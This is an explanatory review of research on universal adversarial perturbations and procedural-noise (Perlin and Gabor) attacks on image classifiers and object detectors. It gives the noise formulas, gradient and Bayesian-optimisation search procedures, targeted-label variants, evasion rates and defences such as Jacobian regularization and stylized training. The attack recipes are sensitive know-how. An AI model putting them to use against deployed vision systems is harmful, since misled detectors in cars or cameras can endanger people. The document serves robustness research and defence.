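# Luis Muñoz-González and Kenneth Co on universal adversarial perturbations and procedural noise attacks

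## Universal perturbations, the research group and its measurements

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small pattern that makes an image-recognition network misclassify a large share of the images it is added to. Between 2018 and 2022, Kenneth Co, Luis Muñoz-González, Emil Lupu and several co-authors, most of them at Imperial College London, studied how easily an attacker can obtain such a pattern, whether training a network differently makes it less vulnerable, and how a defender can detect the pattern or reduce its effect.

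The work belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of how people attack learning systems and how to protect them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, Muñoz-González (2018) separated poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data, from evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model at test time. If an altered input still looks genuine to a person but the model gets it wrong, researchers call it an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) opens with a photograph of a tabby cat. A neural network gave "tabby" a probability of 0.71 for the original photograph. With a faint noise pattern added, "shower curtain" came first at 0.24 and "tabby" dropped to 0.16.

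### From one image to all images

Early evasion attacks were input-specific, meaning the attacker computed a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that a single perturbation could work for nearly all natural images. They reported this in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2017.

Their search starts from a blank pattern and a set of sample images. For each image, the algorithm checks whether the current pattern already changes the network's label. If it does not, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the network's decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. It makes several passes through the images until the share of changed labels reaches a target. With 10,000 sample images, the patterns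 changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels on 50,000 photographs not used in the search, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The patterns changed no pixel value by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Two further results made this a security problem. First, the search needs little data. A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still changed the labels of over 30% of unseen images on one network. Second, the patterns transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one model works against another. The one made for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the other five networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to defend a network by retraining it on perturbed images, but a new pattern still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%.

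An input-specific attack has to solve a new optimization problem for every image, usually with full knowledge of the network. A universal attack solves one problem in advance and adds the resulting perturbation to each image. The attacker does not need to see the image beforehand, which matters for a printed patch or an object in front of a camera. On its research page, the Imperial College London group calls universal perturbations the more dangerous kind because they are easy to apply at scale. That judgement is about indiscriminate attacks, though. In the procedural noise paper, Co and colleagues grant that input-specific perturbations may be easier to craft when the attacker cares about a few particular images or wants one particular wrong answer, and that they are often harder to detect.

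Researchers soon applied universal perturbations to more than photographs. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) cites universal attacks on speech recognition, speaker recognition and text classification. Muñoz-González and Labaca-Castro describe the same approach against malware detectors in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*.

### The group and its papers

Lupu is Professor of Computer Systems and, according to his Imperial College London profile, leads the Resilient Information Systems Security Group. Co joined the group as a PhD student in April 2018, according to its Imperial team page. He already had master's degrees in machine learning and mathematics. Muñoz-González was a research associate there and has since moved to Telefónica Research in Barcelona, according to a University of Manchester talk notice. The London firm DataSpartan funded Co's doctorate,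 and two of his co-authors, Leslie Kanthan and David Martinez Rego, came from the firm.

The procedural noise paper came first, as a preprint in 2018, and showed that computer graphics patterns that take little computation to generate act as universal perturbations. *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) looked more closely at one family of those patterns. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether networks that rely on shape resist universal attacks better than those that rely on texture.

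The defences came later. *Jacobian regularization for mitigating universal adversarial perturbations* (Co, Martinez Rego and Lupu, 2021) describes training networks to react less to small input changes. *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks* (Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues, 2022) combines that training with groups of networks that pool their outputs. Muñoz-González is not an author of either paper, but he co-wrote *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), which presents a way to flag attacked inputs by the unusual activity they cause inside the network. Co's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and mitigating universal adversarial perturbations for computer vision neural networks* (2022), supervised by Lupu and Ben Glocker, brings all this work together.

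| Work | Preprint | Publication | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural noise | 2018 | ACM CCS, London, November 2019 | Co, Muñoz-González, de Maupeou, Lupu |
| Gabor noise | – | ICML workshop, Long Beach, 2019 | Co, Muñoz-González, Lupu |
| Texture and shape | November 2019 | IEEE ICIP, September 2021 | Co, Muñoz-González, Kanthan, Glocker, Lupu |
| Jacobian regularization | April 2021 | Lecture Notes in Computer Science, September 2021 | Co, Martinez Rego, Lupu |
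| Real-time detection | May 2021 | Preprint only | Co, Muñoz-González, Kanthan, Lupu |
| Jacobian Ensembles | April 2022 | ICANN, September 2022 | Co, Martinez-Rego, Hau, Lupu |
| Doctoral thesis | – | Imperial College London, October 2022 | Co |

Co and colleagues first posted the texture and shape paper in November 2019, about seventeen months before the Jacobian regularization paper, and revised it until August 2021. The publication dates obscure this order because the texture and shape paper appeared at its conference in the same month that the Jacobian regularization paper appeared in print.

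### What the attacker knows

How alarming an attack is depends heavily on the knowledge and access it assumes. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal weights, and usually its architecture and training data too. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and learns about the model through queries, each a request for one output. Co and colleagues place a grey-box setting in between, where the attacker has no access to the target model but has similar data. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and relies on the attack transferring to the target.

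A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and has to learn about it by sending queries. A paid service charges for queries, and a flood of odd requests may alert its owner. An attack that needs few queries is therefore a more practical threat than one that needs many, even if both eventually succeed equally often. The procedural noise attack needs very few, and the attacker only has to see the label that the model ranks first, not the probabilities.

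The papers on texture and shape, detection, and Jacobian Ensembles rely mainly on white-box attacks, which they build in much the same way. The attacker adds the current pattern δ to each image in a batch and computes how the total training loss, the sum of L(xᵢ + δ) over the batch, varies with each value in δ. The attacker then adjusts δ slightly to increase the loss, cuts back any value that exceeds the permitted size, and repeats the process with the next batch. Co and colleagues chose this method over the 2016 algorithm because it is more efficient and produces higher evasion rates.

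White-box testing is the right standard for a defence, because a network that withstands only attackers who do not know its internals is not safe for long. Black-box testing is preferable for an attack, because success shows that an outsider can exploit a weakness, not just that the weakness exists.

### How large a change the attacker may make

The network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers. The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one of them. With a limit of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, a value of 100 may become anything from 84 to 116. The attacker may change any number of values, and a universal pattern typically changes nearly all of them.

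The papers give their limits on two scales. The experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, use 0 to 255, and the Jacobian Ensembles experiments use 0 to 1. A limit of 16 on the first scale is about 0.063 on the second, which is less than a third of a limit of 0.2.

| Work | Limit | Share of the full range | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10 of 255 | 3.9% | The label changes |
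| Co and colleagues, procedural noise | 16 of 255 | 6.3% | The label is wrong |
| Co and colleagues, Gabor noise | 12 of 255 | 4.7% | The label changes |
| Co and colleagues, texture and shape | 10 of 255 (main setting) | 3.9% | The label is wrong |
| Co and colleagues, Jacobian Ensembles | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 of 1 | 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% | The label is wrong (given as accuracy) |

The limits are only roughly comparable, even on a common scale. The 20% limit applies to 28-by-28-pixel images of digits or clothes and the 6.3% limit to detailed photographs, so the larger limit is not necessarily the harder test. Patterns with the same limit can also differ in visibility. Co and colleagues point out that people notice broad, slowly varying patterns more readily than fine ones of the same magnitude.

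### Two evasion rates

The universal evasion rate is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies when the attacker adds one given perturbation to all of them. In the procedural noise and detection papers it has this form:

universal evasion rate of s = |{x ∈ X : F(x + s) ≠ τ(x)}| / |X|, where no value in s exceeds ε in size

Here X is the set of test images, s the perturbation, F(x + s) the label that the model gives to the perturbed image, and τ(x) the true label. The Jacobian Ensembles paper instead reports accuracy under attack, so an accuracy of 7.5% corresponds to a universal evasion rate of 92.5%. Even after this conversion, the figures differ in one respect, because Co and colleagues generated perturbations from 50 random starting points and kept the most damaging, so theirs describe a worst case rather than a typical perturbation.

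The input-specific evasion rate is the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation in a set S causes an error. The successful perturbation can differ from image to image, so this rate can be much higher than the universal evasion rate. Co and colleagues tested random noise against the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and found that a typical pattern had a universal evasion rate of 27.0%, while the input-specific rate over the random patterns was 46.8%. The noise was no stronger in the second measurement, but the attacker had many attempts at each image. Adding perturbations to S can raise this rate but never lower it.

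### Two traps in the figures

Most of the group's rates count errors against the true label, so they include images that the model already got wrong and still gets wrong under attack. On the procedural noise paper's test images, a perturbation of zero would score 22.3% against Inception v3 and 29.4% against VGG-19, which are the networks' error rates on clean photographs.

The strongest pattern of Perlin noise, which film-makers use to create natural-looking textures, had a universal evasion rate of 73.2% against Inception v3. The network already misclassified 22.3% of the photographs without the pattern, so the pattern added about 51 percentage points of error. This is still a severe attack, because the network lost about two thirds of the 77.7% it had classified correctly, but the 73.2% rate overstates the pattern's own effect. Subtracting the original error matters even more when comparing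 networks, because a less accurate network has a higher rate before any attack.

The Gabor noise paper follows the other convention. Co and colleagues count an evasion whenever the prediction changes, and say they are not interested in the true labels. A perturbation of zero therefore scores exactly 0%. A change from one wrong label to another counts as a success, and so does a change from a wrong label to the right one. Both conventions are reasonable, since one measures harm to accuracy and the other measures instability, but there is no formula for converting between them. For example, the Perlin figures above are arithmetically consistent with anywhere between 51% and 95% of predictions changing.

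The procedural noise paper and the Gabor paper both report median rates for random noise on Inception v3, but the rates are not directly comparable. The rate is 27.0% at a limit of 16 in the first paper and 13.2% at a limit of 12 in the second. The first figure includes the network's clean error and is less than five points above it, while the second excludes clean error. The figures therefore don't show that raising the limit from 12 to 16 doubles the damage. The term "fooling rate" doesn't identify the measure either, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it for changed labels, while Co and colleagues use it in the texture and shape paper for wrong labels.

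## Attacks on ready-made networks with computer-graphics noise

Graphics programmers usually create textures such as cloud and marble with procedural noise, a short formula with a few adjustable parameters that fills an image with a pattern using very little computation. Co and colleagues tried such formulas as attacks because known universal perturbations looked like procedural noise. Khrulkov and Oseledets, for example, had computed the pattern that most disturbs one chosen layer of a network. They had the most success with early layers, and the resulting patterns resembled Gabor noise, a striped kind of procedural noise. The filters in those layers look similar, since networks trained on photographs tend to develop filters with stripes and blobs of colour there.

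Noise formulas were also practical because each has only four numbers to choose. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so an attacker who can change every value separately would have to choose 268,203.

### How the formulas work

Perlin noise starts from a square grid laid over the image, with a random arrow of length one at every grid point. For a pixel inside a square, each of the four corners contributes a number that says how far the pixel lies from that corner along the corner's arrow. The formula blends the four numbers with weights from the curve s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, which is flat at both ends, so no seams show between squares. The result, p(x, y), is a soft, cloudy pattern. The next step adds copies of it at different scales, called octaves:

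S(x, y) = Σ p(x · 2ⁿ⁻¹/λx, y · 2ⁿ⁻¹/λy), summed over n = 1, …, Ω

The wavelengths λx and λy set the width and height of the grid squares, and each further octave adds detail at half the previous size. Co and colleagues then pass the sum through a sine colour map:

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

As S rises smoothly across the image, the sine oscillates, turning gentle slopes into sharp bands like contour lines on a map. A larger φ makes the bands thinner and more frequent. The four parameters are λx, λy, Ω and φ.

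Gabor noise is built from a small striped patch, the Gabor kernel:

g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)]

The first factor is a round spot that fades towards its edge, with σ controlling its width. The second fills the spot with stripes at a spacing of λ and an angle of ω. The program scatters copies of the kernel over random points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and adds them up:

S(x, y) = (1/ξ) Σₙ Σᵢ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ; σ, λ, ω + nπ/ξ), with n = 1, …, ξ

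The fourth parameter, ξ, is the number of stripe directions. When ξ is 1, all the stripes run the same way, and by 12 the pattern looks much the same in every direction. A final step evens out the contrast so that the stripes reach full strength everywhere.

### Random patterns against five classifiers

Co and colleagues attacked five networks that others had already trained on ImageNet. Four had ordinary training: VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. The fifth was a copy of Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, which is further training on images attacked using other models. The researchers drew 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters and added each one to the same 5,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. For comparison, they used 10,000 patterns of plain random noise, which moves every value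 up or down by the full 16.

The universal evasion rates against Inception v3 were as follows, in per cent:

| Noise | Minimum | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| Gabor | 24.7 | 39.9 | 49.1 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Perlin | 26.4 | 47.2 | 57.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 |

Random noise patterns all have a similarly small effect. Perlin patterns vary widely, and the weakest is no more effective than random noise. But an attacker who picks a Perlin pattern at random has a 50% chance of making the network misclassify more than 57% of photographs, compared with 22.3% when there is no attack.

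The patterns also transfer between networks. The table below shows how the strongest Perlin pattern on Inception v3 performs on all five networks, and then gives input-specific evasion rates. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Error without attack | One Perlin pattern | Any of 10,000 random | Any of 1,000 Gabor | Any of 1,000 Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4 | 86.7 | 57.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
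| ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 77.4 | 55.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Inception v3 | 22.3 | 73.2 | 46.8 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 |

Random noise had ten times as many attempts at each photograph and still trailed Perlin noise by at least 40 points on every network.

Co and colleagues take the 79.4% in the last row as a sign that adversarial training does little against this attack. The training looks more effective in the single-pattern column, where one pattern adds 38 points of error to the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 and 26 to the adversarially trained copy, about a third less. But that pattern was the best one against a different network. Broader, more gradually varying patterns worked better on the adversarially trained copy, where the correlation between Gabor stripe width and evasion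 rate reached 0.90. Co and colleagues suspect that the attacks used in its training produced mostly fine-grained perturbations, leaving it vulnerable to coarse ones.

The noise attacks almost always fail on some photographs and almost always succeed on others, with relatively few in between. Perlin and Gabor noise affect nearly the same photographs. The correlation between an image's sensitivity to one and its sensitivity to the other was 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the network.

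In the Gabor workshop paper, Co and colleagues repeated the test on three networks, with a limit of 12 and stripes in a single direction. The median Gabor pattern changed 55.5% of predictions on VGG-19, 46.8% on ResNet-50 and 34.9% on Inception v3, while the medians for random noise were 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2%. ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so a network's sensitivity to random noise is a poor predictor of its sensitivity to structured noise.

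### Object detection

An object detector has to find each object in an image, draw a box around it and name it, whereas a classifier gives the whole image one label. Co and colleagues added 1,000 patterns of each kind to 1,000 photographs and ran YOLO v3, a fast detector, on them. They measured mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the boxes and names match the true ones. With random noise, the score was about 0.34. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut the score by half or more, and the most damaging pattern, a Gabor one, lowered it to 0.09.

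Perlin noise sharply reduced the share of people the detector found, while the share of its "person" detections that were correct rose slightly. Missing people is a serious failure in a surveillance camera or a car. The detector also missed and falsely detected zebras more often, but it got better at detecting backpacks, books and toasters, perhaps because the test set had few of them.

### Searching for the best pattern

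Because the noise has only four parameters, an attacker can choose them more effectively than by guessing. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when only a few trials are practical. The attacker tries a few settings and records the results. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the result at every untried setting, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The attacker tries the most promising setting, updates the model with the result, and repeats the process.

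"Most promising" has an exact meaning here. Against a single photograph, the attacker wants to push down the probability that the network gives to the true label. Let b be the lowest value so far, m the predicted value at a new setting and s the uncertainty of that prediction. The expected improvement is

EI = s · [γΦ(γ) + n(γ)], with γ = (b − m)/s

where Φ and n are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The value is high where the model predicts a good result, and also where it is very unsure, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first decent pattern.

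This version of the attack needs more access to the network than random patterns do. The attacker must see the network's probabilities, because the label alone gives the optimizer almost no information.

The choice of optimizer made little difference to universal attacks. Co and colleagues searched for a single Perlin pattern using 50 training photographs, and the result had a universal evasion rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 test photographs. With 500 training photographs, the rate was 72.9%. L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that follows estimated slopes, reached between 69.7% and 71.5%, and the best of the 1,000 random patterns had already reached 73.2%. The search also takes more requests to the network than its query count suggests, because the paper counts one evaluation over the whole training set as one query. With 50 photographs, 100 evaluations take 5,000 requests.

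### Where the hundredfold saving comes from

In their abstract, Co and colleagues report fewer than 10 queries per successful attack when attacking one photograph at a time, and call this a 100-fold improvement on existing methods. They compare their attack with the bandit attack of Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, which uses queries to estimate how to change the whole image. All the figures below are for Inception v3 at a limit of 16, and the success rates exclude photographs the network already misclassified.

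| Attack | Query limit | Average queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 70.1 | 86.5% |
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 36.3 (expected) | 91.6% |
| Gabor, Bayesian optimization | 100 | 9.8 | 83.1% |
| Gabor, random parameters | 1,000 | 62.2 (expected) | 86.1% |
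| Bandit | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandit | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

The arithmetic is correct, since 888 divided by 7.0 is 127. But Bayesian optimization accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Random Perlin patterns, with no optimizer, reach the same 91.6% in an expected 36.3 queries. Switching from the bandit attack to random Perlin noise cuts the number of queries by a factof about 24, and optimizing the noise cuts it by a further factor of about five. Most of the gain therefore comes from the four-parameter family. A poorly chosen optimizer can need more queries than random guessing, as L-BFGS did when it got stuck on mediocre patterns.

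The two attacks also differ in success rate. The bandit attack averages 888 queries and succeeds on 96.9% of photographs, the last few of which probably take the most queries. The averages leave out queries used in failed attempts. If every failed attempt uses its full limit, optimized Perlin noise needs about 16 queries per success at a limit of 100, while the bandit attack needs about 1,200 at a limit of 10,000, still roughly 75 times as many. At a limit of 1,000, however, the Perlin figure rises to about 86 because each failure uses 1,000 queries, so this attack is most efficient when the attacker gives up early.

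Allowing ten times as many queries raised the success rate by only 1.2 points, which suggests that no Perlin pattern works for some images. Co and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which does not apply to attacks that can change each pixel freely. More parameters would widen the range of patterns, but might reduce the high success rate that makes random patterns useful.

### Why the patterns might work

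Co and colleagues suggest that the networks are too sensitive to low-level features, the edges, stripes and simple textures that early layers detect in any photograph. They cite the labels that the attacked networks gave as evidence. If a noise pattern worked by resembling a particular object, most errors should fall on one label, but about 90% of Gabor patterns sent no more than 9% of images to any single label. However, the strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 made the network label 37.8% of the images it fooled as "window screen", and Perlin noise often produced "brain coral". Because the errors are usually spread across many labels, the attacker can rarely choose which mistake the network makes.

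The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. It consists of the likeness between noise, filters and earlier perturbations, the spread of labels, and the agreement between networks. Neither 2019 paper includes measurements of what the noise does to activity inside a network, and the Gabor paper lists this as future work. The agreement between networks also has other possible causes. Co and colleagues note that the classifiers shared their training photographs, their learning algorithms and many of their components. The researchers doubt that a preference for texture over shape is the full explanation, partly because YOLO v3, which has to locate objects, was vulnerable too.

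If the explanation is right, the weakness could spread through reuse. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet, freeze its early layers and retrain only the later ones for a new task. The frozen layers would keep the sensitivity. Co and colleagues call this a systemic threat but did not test any retrained network.

They also expected similar weaknesses outside computer vision. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, Muñoz-González, Labaca-Castro and others looked for sequences of changes that help many malicious programs evade a detector without breaking the programs. They then trained detectors on programs altered in this way to make the detectors harder to evade.

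### Later noise attacks

Co and colleagues proposed procedural noise as a standard test of robustness, and other researchers soon used it as one. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues included a Gabor attack among six meant to show how defences cope with attacks their designers had not planned for. They took the contrast-evening step from the Gabor workshop paper but assumed a different attacker, who knows the network's weights, tunes the noise for each image and aims at a chosen wrong label. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 4.9 against Gabor noise, on a scale where 100 means that a network does as well as one trained specifically against the attack.

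Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tried two more formulas. Simplex noise is similar to Perlin noise but uses a triangular grid and takes less computation. Worley noise scatters points over the image and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, producing a pattern of cells. When the change to each pixel was limited to 0.0465 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 12 out of 255, Worley noise had a universal evasion rate of 63.4% on Inception v3, and the best version of Simplex noise had a rate of 50.7%.

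Yan and colleagues conclude that Simplex and Worley noise both beat the earlier noise attacks, but on ImageNet their defence experiments support this only for Worley noise. At the same limit, an undefended Inception v3 was 53.4% accurate under Perlin noise, about 73% under Simplex noise and about 33% under Worley noise. Simplex noise was by far the weakest attack of the three, and the 73% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the 50.7% evasion rate given earlier in the same paper. The Perlin noise in these tests also had a fixed period and sine frequency, so it was not the strongest that a search could find.

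Adversarial training appears more useful in the same experiments than it did in 2019. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, an adversarially trained network kept at least 85% accuracy under every kind of noise, while the undefended one fell as low as 48%. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where ensemble adversarial training raised accuracy under Perlin noise from 53.4% to 64.7%.

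Recent papers still use Perlin noise. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses it to attack YOLOv5, a later detector in the YOLO series, and trains a second network to clean the images. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) layers it into artificial fog to mislead classifiers of aerial and satellite images. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) uses it as one of three kinds of noise to test a training method.

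### Newer models and deployed services

The networks in the 2019 experiments are now old, and many current systems use vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another instead of sliding small filters across it. Attack results on older networks can be a poor guide to results on transformers. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared several black-box attacks with a limit of 100 queries per image. One of them, MCGAttack, which is first trained on substitute models, succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50, with an average of 4.2 queries, but on only 26.6% and 23.8% against the transformers DeiT and Swin. The switch to transformers is probably not the only reason for the drop, because the rate also fell to 49.4% on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The query-based attacks compared did not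 include procedural noise, so it remains unclear how well Perlin patterns would work against the same transformers.

Universal perturbations do work on newer models, at least when the attacker optimizes them. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which handle images and text together. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) describes a single pattern computed on a transformer version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In one set of results, the pattern disrupted 76.9% of searches for a matching text on that model, 39.6% on a convolutional version of CLIP, and between 4% and 10% on four other models. In a second set, the rate on those four models was 21% to 29%, still far below the rate on the original model. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several images at once, and its perturbations kept a success rate of about 70% against each of two defences.

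Attacks on robots and cars can have more serious consequences. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no optimization, the robot failed 84.9% of its tasks on average, compared with 48.5% under smoother Gaussian noise. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models.

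Co and colleagues ran all of their 2019 experiments on public models rather than live services, with full control over how the image reached the network. A commercial service may resize or compress an upload first, use a network that was trained differently, withhold its probabilities or limit the number of queries. The 73% evasion rate on Inception v3 therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate for any particular company's service. The tests do show that components developers commonly reuse have this weakness. The owner of a service can check for it with little effort by running a thousand random patterns through the complete system on the service's own images.

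## Comparing networks trained on texture and on shape

Perlin and Gabor noise are textures, so a network that recognises objects by their shape might resist them. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on surface texture. They also argued that training on different images can shift networks towards shape, and that this shift makes them more robust to ordinary image damage such as noise or fog. Co and colleagues tested whether this shift also protects networks from universal perturbations.

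The evidence for the texture claim came from images whose shape and texture conflicted. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the look of another, to put elephant skin on a cat. A standard ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. They made 1,280 such images and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of those answers, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of the ResNet-50's.

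To change this, they built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. The object's outline mostly survives, but its surface no longer helps identify the label. As a check, they trained a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 10.0% of stylized ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

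The robustness claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On a benchmark of 15 common corruptions, where a lower score is better, the standard network scored 76.7 and the one trained only on stylized images scored 77.3. The stylized-image network did better on noise but worse on several kinds of blur and on changes in brightness. A network trained on both sets of images scored 69.3, a clear improvement, so variety in the training data may matter as much as shape.

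### Four versions of one network

Co and colleagues attacked four ResNet-50s from this earlier work. The first was trained on ImageNet, the second on Stylized-ImageNet, and the third on both. The fourth is the third network fine-tuned on ImageNet alone. Because all four have the same architecture, differences in vulnerability should come from the training.

The comparison is well controlled, but not perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues started training from a network already trained on ImageNet, so even the "stylized only" network had learned from ordinary photographs. The length of training also varied. With one network per recipe, the comparison can't show how much results differ between runs of the same recipe.

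Each attack was white-box and used the group's usual search over batches of images. With η as the step size and ∇L as the gradient, the direction of change that raises the loss, one step is

δ ← clip(δ + η · Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + δ), −ε, ε)

Adding the gradients over a batch makes the pattern universal, because changes that help the attacker on one image but hurt on another cancel out, while changes that help on most images accumulate.

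Co and colleagues fitted each pattern to all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and do not mention a separate test set. They therefore probably measured their rates on the same images, which may slightly overstate the attack's success, though it would do so for all four networks.

The table gives universal evasion rates in per cent at a limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The first row is each network's error without an attack.

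| Pattern made for | Tested on ImageNet network | Tested on fine-tuned network | Tested on mixed network | Tested on stylized-only network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet network | 92.5 | 81.9 | 63.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned network | 85.4 | 88.2 | 66.3 | 49.3 |
| Mixed network | 86.9 | 85.5 | 91.7 | 70.0 |
| Stylized-only network | 56.5 | 57.2 | 69.9 | 92.4 |

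Every network fails badly against its own pattern. Co and colleagues write that these failure rates all exceed 90%, but their matrix lists 88.2% for the fine-tuned network. Stylized training gave no meaningful protection here, as the ImageNet network lost 90% of its original accuracy and the stylized-only network lost 87%.

The ImageNet network's pattern transferred poorly to the stylized-only network. The error rate with the pattern was 48.3%, but that network already misclassified 39.8% of the photographs without it, so the pattern added only about 8 points. The raw rate therefore understates the network's resistance. However, the stylized-only network is also 16 points less accurate than the ImageNet one when neither is attacked.

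Co and colleagues conclude that stylized training changes which features an attacker can exploit but does not remove the vulnerability. Their claim that the vulnerability remains is well supported. They infer the change in features from the transfer rates and the patterns' appearance, and the change seems to be partial. The stylized-only network's pattern added about 33 points of error to the ImageNet network, far more than the reverse attack did. Both figures should be small if the two networks had entirely separate weaknesses. Their shared starting point on ImageNet may explain some of the overlap.

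The fine-tuned network reacted to every pattern much as the ImageNet one did, so the final round of training on ordinary photographs seems to have undone most of the change. Patterns made with the mixed network transferred best, causing error rates of at least 70% on all four ResNet-50s and on two other architectures, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. Co and colleagues suspect that this network had learned more general features. A substitute model trained on both kinds of image would be a good choice for an attacker without access to the target.

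With gradient steps, the attacker can also choose which wrong label the network gives, which is rarely possible with procedural noise. The attacker replaces the true labels with the chosen label and lowers the loss instead of raising it. Co and colleagues made a pattern for each of the 1,000 labels on three of the networks, and most patterns made the network give the chosen label to 50% to 70% of images. The "police van" pattern succeeded on 54.6% of images with the ImageNet network, 68.1% with the stylized-only network and 41.1% with the mixed network. Overall, only the mixed network was harder to target than the ImageNet network, and the difference was slight.

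These findings concern universal attacks. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports a result that suggests the opposite for input-specific attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on both image sets withstood one such attack better than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone.

### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the premise behind stylized training. They object that the conflicting images did not cleanly separate texture from shape. The added texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it took up more area than the shape because it covered the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

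Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. A smoothing filter reduced texture. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape, meaning parts and short contours. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture, 83% with the coarse shuffle and 28% with the fine one. The twenty people in the study kept 98%, 97% and 76%, respectively. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

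The test does not fully support that conclusion. They measured the filter's effect and found that it left about half of the texture in place, and they acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial block edges that could confuse a network. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence.

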